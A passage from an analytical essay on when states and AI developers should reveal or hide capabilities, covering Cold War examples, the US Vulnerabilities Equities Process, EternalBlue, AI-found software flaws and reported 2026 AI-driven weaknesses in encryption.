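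By the 1980s American officials were far more open. Chiefs of naval operations, the navy's most senior officers, discussed the recovered capability in public, including before Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they knew much about how the Americans found them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them it was too high to climb. Long judged this fairly effective.

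The change fits the theory, but it has other possible explanations. The Soviets already knew from Walker that the Americans could track their submarines. Brodie had argued that once a rival knows a weapon exists, further disclosure does little harm unless it includes technical details. American officials may therefore have been risking less than they thought.

The contrast between the silent and open periods may also be too sharp. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) reviewed official American statements from 1970 to 1985 and found that they had implied all along that the navy would attack Soviet missile submarines in a war. When Admiral Watkins said so explicitly in January 1986, Perse thought his bluntness might have surprised the Soviets but the content could not have. Perse inferred Soviet beliefs from American statements, which are weaker evidence than Soviet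 records would be. Watkins was also mainly announcing what the navy intended to do, and a rival can learn that without learning much about whether the navy could do it.

It's also hard to tell what the openness achieved. The Soviets had moved their submarines closer to home before it began, and their state collapsed within a few years for many other reasons.

### Revelation and copying

Green and Long's two conditions concern what the owner loses when a rival finds a countermeasure. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange in the same journal, also warns that revealing a capability can spread the technology. The rival and countries that were never the intended audience may build their own versions.

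This objection has some force. The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly, and Mahnken reports that it influenced the design of the similar-looking Soviet Tu-160. Green and Long's second condition covers part of the danger, because a rival that lacks the skill to counter a technology often lacks the skill to copy it. But a technology can be much easier to copy than to counter, as Window was. An owner therefore needs to consider how much harm a copy would do, as well as how much of its own advantage it would lose.

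A rival can learn a lot just from knowing that something is possible. Brodie said the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it existed, and the United States revealed that at Hiroshima. Soviet leaders already knew of the bomb, but Brodie argued that its use sharpened their desire to copy it, showed them how much the Americans valued strategic bombing, and ensured that the weapon could never wholly surprise them. After Hiroshima, secrecy could do little more than delay the first Soviet bomb, which came in 1949, and make it less efficient.

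The same thing happens in ordinary research. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and would be worth $5 billion if it worked. A company that gives it a 10 percent chance expects a return of only $500 million and should not fund it. If a competitor announces that it has succeeded, the company might raise its estimate to 60 percent. The expected return is then $3 billion, even though the competitor has revealed nothing about its method. Failures also become less discouraging, because the company's researchers know that a working method exists.

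Brodie thought that a rival who knew a weapon existed was still far from being able to build one. The rival also needed blueprints, photographs, models or accounts of how the original researchers had overcome their difficulties. AI may make this knowledge easier to get. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models could supply some of the practical know-how that nuclear programmes have had to get from experienced people. If they are right, announcing that a weapon works will help rivals more than it used to.

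### Partial disclosure and bluffing

A state can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long, Holmes (2020) suggests that a navy could show it can hit ships from a certain distance without releasing technical data about the missile. The United States did something like this with stealth aircraft.

The defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced in August 1980 that the United States was developing stealth aircraft. Mahnken attributes the announcement partly to election politics, since the administration had been criticised for cancelling the B-1 bomber, and partly to a recognition that large budgets would soon be hard to hide. The air force kept quiet about the F-117 for five years after it became operational in 1983, then unveiled it twelve days before showing the public the larger B-2. The Pentagon reportedly also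 fed the Soviets misleading technical information. Green and Long cite a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

The Americans also knew more than most holders of a secret do about their rival's ability to respond, which gave them unusually good reason to think they could safely reveal the capability. A spy in a Soviet radar design bureau was telling them how far behind Soviet research was, and in 1985 American intelligence estimated that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least ten years.

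The B-1 was designed to fly low, under Soviet radar, and American strategists expected it to encourage the Soviets to keep spending heavily on air defence. Caspar Weinberger, a later defence secretary, claimed that the ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had already cost Moscow over $120 billion, but this was in a budget report to Congress, where he had an incentive to defend military spending. The Soviets had been spending lavishly on air defence since 1945, so it's hard to know how much the B-1 added.

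A state can also claim a capability it doesn't have. In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, the United States tested an interceptor designed to hit incoming missiles. The program's directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, the directors removed the explosives but made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it.

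The Pentagon dropped the deception, partly because discovery would have damaged the reputation of American technology in general. Mahnken cites the Soviet ambassador's recollection that his leaders treated missile defence as a real threat. But the ambassador was describing their reaction to a statement by President Reagan, so we can learn little from his recollection about whether the rigged tests worked.

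Bluffing can also provoke a rival into building more weapons. In 1955 the Soviet air force staged a flyover that made its small fleet of long-range bombers look much larger. The Americans responded to the supposed "bomber gap" by building more bombers.

### What an AI announcement gives away

AI developers reveal most of what their models can do because they have to impress customers, investors and recruits. Weapons makers once did much the same. Brodie describes how Krupp, the German arms firm, invited artillery experts from the world's main powers to watch demonstrations of its guns in the 1870s because it wanted to sell to those powers.

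Different announcements reveal different things. A benchmark score, the result on a standard set of test problems, shows roughly how good a model is but almost nothing about how the company built it. A demonstration shows which tasks the model can do and perhaps how quickly. A safety report may be more useful to a foreign government than either, because it often describes how well the model did on tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Public access reveals the most, because competitors can run their own tests on the model and train their own models on its answers.

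In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that did much better at mathematics and programming because it reasoned at length before answering. The company showed the results but hid the full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many of the same tests. Every competitor could learn from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, but that knowledge alone may not explain R1. DeepSeek may already have been working on something similar, and OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models.

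R1 also shows that disclosing a lot about an AI system can make claims about it believable. Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) calls the unveiling of DeepSeek a strategic shock to American policymakers, because they had assumed that China could not produce advanced, competitive AI at scale. They could hardly dismiss it as a boast, since DeepSeek had published the model for anyone to download and test, along with a description of how it was trained.

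Green and Long's first condition will often favour disclosure in AI, because a developer with a better model nearly ready loses little by showing the current one. The second condition depends on what the developer reveals. A rival can quickly patch a software flaw but cannot quickly counter a competitor's faster research. A government that revealed a large general lead in AI would therefore have less reason to fear a quick countermeasure than a much greater effort by its rival to catch up.

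Claims about an AI model's abilities are hard to check without public access to the model. The test questions may have been in its training data. Its developer may have spent a large sum on each answer, reported only the best of many attempts, or left failures out of a demonstration. Outside testers can catch some of this by using new questions, but a rival government may not trust testers the developer chose.

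Some results are hard to find but easy to check. If a developer publishes a proof that solves a famous open problem, mathematicians anywhere can verify it without seeing the model. Publishing the prime factors of a very large number would also prove an ability to break some encryption, but it would warn everyone to change their encryption. A developer could reveal less by announcing that it had found a weakness without describing the method or naming the algorithm, but a rival could not check the claim.

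A single impressive result doesn't show how much the model can do or how often it succeeds. A sceptical rival would learn more by choosing new problems itself and seeing how quickly the model solved them, but its experts would then also learn where the model fails. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, describes a similar problem. It argues that when a technology is closely integrated into a country's economy and armed forces, proving compliance with an agreement on it may expose the country's other capabilities. AI is such a technology, so a government that opened a secret model to inspection could reveal much more than the ability it wanted its rival to fear.

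## Hoarding or reporting software flaws

A government usually reveals a secret weapon to influence a rival, but it may have to reveal a software flaw to protect its own people, who run the same software as the rival. Britain could keep quiet about Enigma's weaknesses without putting its own messages at risk, because British forces used a different machine, Typex. An American agency that finds a zero-day in Windows has found a way into both government offices in Moscow and hospitals in Ohio. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, the hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

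The agency can't quietly fix only its own country's computers. The software's maker normally has to write the fix, called a patch, and sends it to customers everywhere. Rivals install the patch too, and they can often work out what the flaw was by comparing the old version with the new one.

### How the US government decides

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests an agency has at stake. The Obama administration created the process, but the White House first explained it publicly in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the timing to growing concern about hoarded flaws and about classified hacking tools that the government had lost and others had used in large attacks.

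Under the 2017 charter, an Equities Review Board decides whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. An official on the National Security Council staff directs the process, and the NSA runs its secretariat. The NSA defends American networks as well as breaking into foreign ones, but it is an odd choice of record-keeper because it probably has more to lose from disclosure than any other member.

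A decision goes through these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known sends it to the secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, it has seven business days to reach agreement with the agency that submitted the flaw. If they fail, the case goes to the board, which meets monthly.
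4. The board looks for a consensus and otherwise takes a majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The charter sorts the board's criteria into four groups. On the defensive side, members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to learn of the flaw, and whether users would install a patch if the maker wrote one. They weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, and whether the agencies have another way to get the same result. The other two groups cover the harm to relations with companies and with foreign governments if they learned that Washington had known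 about the flaw. The charter assigns no weights to the criteria, so a board with different members could decide differently about the same flaw.

Between keeping a flaw secret and reporting it, the board can also advise people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, restrict how agencies use it, warn allies in secret, or tell the software's maker indirectly. An indirect warning is a sort of cover source, since it protects the software's users without showing the maker that an intelligence agency knew about the flaw.

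Some flaws are exempt, including those an agency holds under an agreement with a partner and those involved in certain sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. The partner exemption could be large, because agencies buy exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from private companies that may forbid them to share the details. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI declined to submit the method it had bought for opening a dead terrorist's iPhone, saying it had not bought the technical details.

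Outsiders can't tell how the process works in practice. Congress has since required an annual count of disclosures, and the first count made public was 39, for 2023. It did not include the number of flaws the government kept, so it is consistent with either a generous policy or a very restrictive one.

The main change in 2026 was a new clearinghouse alongside the equities process. An executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to set it up so that government and industry could coordinate finding and fixing flaws. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is in the Treasury and was already operating when the administration announced it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the director of the NSA among its members. Gold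 Eagle's purpose is defensive, but companies may hesitate to send it unpatched flaws if they suspect that the NSA will use them before they are fixed. Rapid7, a security company, has called on the government to update the equities process as well, among other proposals on flaws that AI finds.

### EternalBlue

The best-known hoarded flaw was in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. The NSA built an exploit for it called EternalBlue, which could take over a computer without its user clicking on anything. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. They said that the NSA had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but that the intelligence it produced was too good to give up.

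In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. In April the group released one of the tools, EternalBlue. In May an attack called WannaCry used EternalBlue to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, which combined EternalBlue with a tool for stealing passwords. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

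This happened because somebody stole the flaw, without anyone having to rediscover it. An agency that estimates only how likely others are to find a flaw independently will therefore underestimate the risk of keeping it secret. Using a flaw can also reveal it to others. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group was using versions of some of the NSA's tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The group may have reconstructed them after watching an American attack.

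Microsoft released a patch for the EternalBlue flaw two months before WannaCry struck, but the victims had not installed it. The episode therefore does not show that early disclosure would have prevented the damage. If the NSA had reported the flaw in, say, 2012, many more computers would have had the patch by 2017, although some would still have lacked it. The case against the NSA is that it kept such a severe flaw secret for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of it.

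### How long flaws used to stay secret

The argument for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on rediscovery, the chance that someone else will find it. Two groups of researchers published conflicting estimates of this chance in 2017.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on rare access to the records of a private group that found flaws and wrote exploits for them. The records covered just over 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stock in a typical year, and under 1 percent within 90 days.

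The average life and the yearly rate do not fit together very well. If flaws were lost at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13 percent of the stock a year, more than twice the 5.7 percent. This is probably partly because 5.7 percent is a median, and the results varied so much that a few bad years could shorten the average life without changing the median. Some flaws may also have become public for other reasons, such as publication by the researchers who found them. An official who remembered only the 5.7 percent would be too confident about keeping a flaw for long.

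*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public and company records of more than 2,600 serious flaws to count how often two different parties reported the same one to the software's maker. The overall rate was 12.7 percent, with rates of 10.8 percent for Google's Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android phones. An earlier version of the study put the browser rates about three points higher. The researchers lowered them after finding that some duplicates in Google's records came from Google's own automatic testing, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

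The two studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart's exploits came from specialists who looked for flaws useful in an attack, often by studying code by hand. The public looked for other flaws, often with automatic tools that feed a program random data until it crashes, so the two sets overlapped less. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to its maker, and many of them probably used similar tools on the same popular programs. Their method also misses discoveries made after a patch is public, because nobody has much reason to report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. They therefore thought their figures were probably too low.

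An intelligence agency would do best to start from Ablon and Bogart's figures, since their exploits look more like the ones it would keep. It should then raise those figures, because neither study could detect a foreign agency that had found a flaw and kept quiet about it. The NSA should worry most about that kind of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues note that outsiders had already found one of the five serious flaws in the NSA stock leaked by the Shadow Brokers, but they warn against reading much into so small a sample.

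At the newer rate of 5.7 percent a year, the chance that all four of Stuxnet's zero-days would stay unknown for three years is about 49 percent. The older browser figures implied a chance of 80 percent or more. The newer figures therefore give much more support to Axelrod and Iliev's judgement that the worm would not stay usable for long.

All of this evidence comes from a period when people, helped by fairly crude tools, found nearly all the flaws. That period is over, so officials should not use its rates to decide which flaws to keep secret today.

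### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic announced that a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

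Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October it was offering security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models.

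For flaws that still had no patch, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. A match proves that Anthropic had the description when it published the hash, which helps solve the problem of proving a secret capability without giving it away. Until Anthropic publishes the description, though, a rival has to take its word that the hash represents a real flaw.

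Finding flaws has proved much easier than fixing them. Anthropic reported in its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that some maintainers of free, open-source software had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. According to Anthropic's (2026) running count for open-source software, its models had identified almost 38,000 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about one in eight.

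A private company therefore held far more zero-days than people had imagined the NSA had. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, had estimated in 2016 that the US government kept dozens. The equities process applies to federal agencies, so nobody could use it to make Anthropic report the flaws it found. Anthropic reported them under its own policy, which follows the industry custom of giving a software maker 90 days' notice before publishing the details. Another developer with the same model could have kept the flaws secret or sold them.

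### Faster rediscovery

If one model can find a flaw, another model can probably find it too. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested this by giving ten models the files that contained flaws AI had already found. Together, the models rediscovered most of the flaws, although no single run did. Running the same model again helped, and spreading the runs across different models helped more, because the models missed different flaws. The test was easier than a real search, in which a model would first have to work out which files to examine.

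*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026), a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, quotes a developer who was receiving reports of the same flaw from separate groups using AI before the flaw was public. Another participant argued that people should treat any flaw found by AI as already known. Someone who disagreed had sent about a dozen reports to a large project, and none had come back as a duplicate.

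Rival developers are also catching up quickly. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete both simulated cyberattacks that the UK government's AI Security Institute then used as tests. Later in June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that OpenAI was close behind, and that China and Japan, with much cheaper models, had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected. The Japanese company Sakana AI claimed to match Mythos Preview by switching between models that anyone could already use. If that is right, a rival may not need its own frontier model to find the same flaws.

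Outsiders can't be sure how far other countries' AI has advanced. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that China had very good models it was keeping private. An American agency that assumes only it can find a certain flaw could be repeating the mistake of the German cipher specialists, who judged what an enemy could do by what they could do themselves.

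So far, the many flaws discovered with AI have not been unusually dangerous. CyberScoop reported on a study by the security company VulnCheck, which identified 1,061 flaws credited to AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for all flaws. But the study covers only disclosed flaws and detected attacks, so its figures would not include a flaw that a government had kept secret and was quietly using.

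None of this evidence gives a yearly rate of rediscovery, but a calculation shows how much the rate matters. If the chance of rediscovery is 6 percent every year, a flaw has about an 83 percent chance of staying exclusive for three years (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). If the yearly chance is 50 percent, a figure used purely for illustration, that falls to 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
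|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94% | 83% | 73% |
| 13% | 87% | 66% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |

An agency with 40 such flaws could expect to have about 33 to itself after three years at the lowest rate and 5 at the highest, but it would not know which 5.

### Reporting, using, or both

Faster rediscovery strengthens the case for reporting flaws. Suppose an agency gains 1 unit of value from keeping a flaw for a year, but its own country suffers a larger harm if a rival finds the flaw and uses it. If the chance of rediscovery that year is 6 percent, keeping the flaw is worthwhile as long as the harm would be less than about 17 units. At 50 percent, the limit falls to 2 units, and very few flaws in widely used software would do so little harm.

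AI also means that an agency loses less by reporting a flaw, because it can more easily find another. But its rivals can also replace a lost flaw more easily. Ablon and Bogart pointed out that if software is full of flaws, reporting one protects people only modestly, since an attacker can use a different one. The value of disclosure therefore depends on whether defenders can fix so many flaws that attackers run out. There are some signs that they can. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Software makers can also have a model check new code before anyone uses it.

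Repairing software flaws is the slow part. Pesoli and Errico (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that secret zero-days will matter less, and that the contest will depend on how quickly defenders can check reports and release patches. Anthropic's count supports their argument, since maintainers have fixed only one in eight of the flaws reported to them. At that rate, sending another thousand reports does little good unless someone also helps to write the patches.

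An agency that thinks only about attack would draw a different lesson from faster rediscovery. By Axelrod's reasoning about timing, a resource that will soon stop working should be used now, so the agency should use its flaws quickly instead of saving them for a crisis. This only partly conflicts with disclosure, because the agency can use a flaw briefly and then report it. The NSA appears to have done this for years. In 2015 it announced that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say when it had disclosed them. Reuters then reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used the flaws first.

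How long an agency can reasonably wait before reporting a flaw depends on how quickly others are likely to rediscover it. A 50 percent chance of rediscovery in a year is equivalent to about 5.6 percent in a month, so using a flaw for one month before reporting it would be roughly as risky as using it for a full year on Ablon and Bogart's figures. A month could be defensible for a flaw that gives access to a very important target, but it would be much harder to justify for something like EternalBlue, which lets an attacker reach millions of computers in a few days.

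An agency could also report a flaw at once and keep using it until the target installs the patch. Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and many organisations then take months to install the update. This approach is better for the public than using the flaw before reporting it, because it doesn't delay the repair. But other attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, and companies would be less willing to work with a government that was breaking into their customers' computers during the repair.

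Agencies have a better case for keeping a flaw secret when only the rival runs the software, as with a weapons system's control program or a foreign army's own operating system. Leaving the flaw unpatched exposes few of the agency's own citizens, much as keeping Enigma's weaknesses secret exposed no British messages. If China and Russia continue to replace American software with their own, more of the flaws that American agencies find will be of this kind, as will more of those that Chinese and Russian agencies find in American software.

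## Secret codebreaking advances and stored messages

A secret method of breaking ciphers in current use is the closest modern counterpart to Ultra. Anyone who first finds a weakness in the mathematics of encryption and keeps quiet can read other people's messages until the encryption is replaced. Such a weakness is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw because it affects every program that uses that mathematics. No single company can patch it, so thousands of organisations have to replace the encryption in browsers, bank systems, satellites and smart cards, which takes years.

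The owner of such a method could easily hide some uses of it. An eavesdropper who copies traffic from a cable and decrypts it elsewhere leaves no trace on the sender's or receiver's computer. Forging a digital signature, which proves who sent a message or wrote a program, is riskier because the forgery is evidence. In 2012 researchers found that the makers of Flame, a spying program, had forged a Microsoft certificate so that Windows would accept Flame as an official update. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens worked backwards from the forged certificate and found that it came from an unpublished form of attack.

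### How long secret mathematics has stayed ahead

GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, invented public-key cryptography before anyone outside the agency did. By 1970 James Ellis had worked out that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but had no practical way of doing it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. The American academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, with a method equivalent to Williamson's. A year later three researchers at MIT invented RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

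GCHQ gained little from being first. It hardly used the invention before the academics published theirs, and a better way to protect messages didn't help it read anyone else's.

Differential cryptanalysis was a more valuable secret, because it is a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and looks at how the results differ. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to work out part of the key. IBM researchers discovered the technique in 1974 while designing the cipher that became DES, the US government's standard for civilian encryption. The NSA already knew about it and asked IBM to keep it secret. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed IBM's earlier discovery in 1994.

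Long before then, critics had suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables that DES uses to scramble each message. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables. The designers had in fact chosen them to resist an attack that the critics had never heard of. The NSA did weaken DES, but by pressing for a short key, which eventually made it practical to try every key.

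In 1993 the US government published SHA, an NSA design for producing hashes. Two years later it issued a new version with one small operation added, saying only that the change corrected a flaw. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that worked much better against the first version than against the second.

| Discovery | Known in secret by | Published | Lead |
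|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| Method later called RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie and Hellman's method | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years |
| Flaw in the first SHA | 1995 or earlier | 1998 | At least 3 years |

The table probably makes secret leads look shorter than they usually were, because it can include only the ones that ended. If an agency discovered something in 1985 that nobody else has found, it isn't in the table. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of NSA documents revealed a lot about the agency's hacking but very little about its codebreaking.

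### Venona and the value of old messages

Codebreakers can also use a new method of breaking ciphers on messages they recorded before they had it. In February 1943 the US Army began a project, later called Venona, to study Soviet diplomatic telegrams it had been collecting. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a pad. If the digits are truly random and the clerks use each page of the pad only once, nobody can break this system.

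In early 1942, under wartime pressure, the Soviet organisation that made the pads printed thousands of pages twice. Suppose two clerks used the same page, with the digits 3975, for the code groups 4821 and 1630. They added each column without carrying, so they sent 7796 and 4505. A codebreaker who subtracts the second message from the first, column by column, gets 3291. Subtracting the original code groups in the same way also gives 3291. The pad has cancelled out, so the codebreaker has only the codebook left to solve.

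This took years. American codebreakers found the first evidence of duplicate pages in late 1943. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner read a telegram from 1944 that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. In 1949 other wartime telegrams helped identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed bomb secrets to the Soviets from Los Alamos. The project continued until 1980 and translated about 3,000 messages, many only partially. Success depended heavily on which pages the Soviets had reused. The Americans read about half of the telegrams that Soviet intelligence sent between New York and Moscow in 1944, but fewer than one in fifty from 1945.

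Soviet intelligence learned of Venona from its own spies in the late 1940s, but by then it could do little because the Americans had already copied the telegrams. Germany, by contrast, could have protected its future messages by replacing Enigma. Venona also remained useful for so long because the telegrams could reveal the identities of spies, which may matter for decades, whereas a convoy's position is worthless within days.

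The modern version of this is called "harvest now, decrypt later". An eavesdropper records encrypted traffic today in the hope of reading it when better methods exist. Two computers usually begin a secure connection by exchanging public numbers, which each uses to work out the same secret key. The eavesdropper can record those numbers along with the encrypted messages that follow. Anyone who later learns to work out the key from the public numbers can read the whole recorded conversation.

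The NSA warned in 2023 that this could be devastating for information that must stay secret for a long time. In December 2026 it said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. It gave no evidence, but the claim is easy to believe, since the NSA has done the same. Its rules, which the *Guardian* published in 2013, allowed it to keep encrypted communications for as long as codebreakers might need them. Nobody can store all the world's traffic, so an agency must guess which messages will still be worth reading.

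Signatures are different because someone who learns to forge a bank's signature in 2035 can't go back and impersonate the bank in 2026. Organisations therefore have good reason to first replace the encryption that keeps messages secret, and then replace their signatures soon afterwards.

### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether an organisation has left this too late. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it needs to migrate to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. The organisation is in trouble if

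x + y > z

The last message under the old encryption goes out in year *y* and has to stay secret for *x* years, until year *x* + *y*. If someone breaks the encryption in an earlier year, *z*, an eavesdropper who kept a copy can read the message too early. In total, *x* + *y* − *z* years' worth of messages are exposed in this way.

Suppose migration takes four years and the break comes in ten. The periods of secrecy in this table are only illustrations.

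| Data | Must stay secret for (*x*) | *x* + *y* | Years of messages exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card numbers | 3 years | 7 | None |
| Positions in trade talks | 10 years | 14 | 4 |
| Identity of a spy | 40 years | 44 | 34 |

For the spy, 30 of those 34 years have already passed, and no migration can protect messages that a rival recorded during them. The government can still protect later messages, and each year it cuts from the migration protects one more year of them.

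Mosca's test depends on knowing *z*, and a secret lead makes *z* smaller than it looks. If researchers expect to break a cipher in ten years but a rival agency is four years ahead of them, *z* for that rival is six years. At that value, even the card numbers fail the test by a year. The secret leads in the historical cases above lasted between two years and at least sixteen.

Until 2026 most people who estimated *z* were thinking about quantum computers, which use the physics of very small systems to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break both of the main kinds of public-key encryption. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to make a very large number. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer adds a point on a curve to itself many times. The private key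 is the number of times, and the public key is the point where it ended up. Working out the private key from the public key is supposed to be very hard.

Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break widely used encryption have fallen quickly, though nobody has built such a machine. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take eight hours on a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney reduced that to under a million qubits running for less than a week. In March 2026 researchers at Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve, a widely used size, in minutes. Other groups have proposed designs with only tens of thousands of qubits that would run for days or longer.

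Migration is slow as well. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every system that carries classified information. If *z* is ten years, a 20-year migration fails Mosca's test even for data that must stay secret for only a day.

Governments and companies had begun to hurry their move to post-quantum cryptography before the AI discoveries became public. It resists quantum computers because it uses different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves. In March 2026 Google moved its recommended migration deadline to 2029 (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*). An executive order in June gave American agencies until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The most important systems must switch to the new methods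 for key agreement by 2030 and for signatures by 2031.

### The discoveries of 2026

AI found a way to weaken some of the old encryption before anyone had built a large quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the outline in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models "in recent months", each company's researchers had independently discovered that some of the encryption used on the internet was weaker than people thought. The weaknesses come from the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. The companies promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

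Most of the rest comes from journalists citing anonymous sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private talks had been going on since the summer. In them, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a government AI-testing office that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

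The NSA asked the companies to pause cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the *New York Times*' account that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied, but Reuters' sources said all three did. One source in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, said Anthropic's pause began in October. Google's work reportedly stopped in November.

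The secret began to come out on 30 November, when *The Information* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" (int08h, 2026, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*). Rumours about an attack were also spreading online and grew more specific over about two weeks (Cook, 2026, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*).

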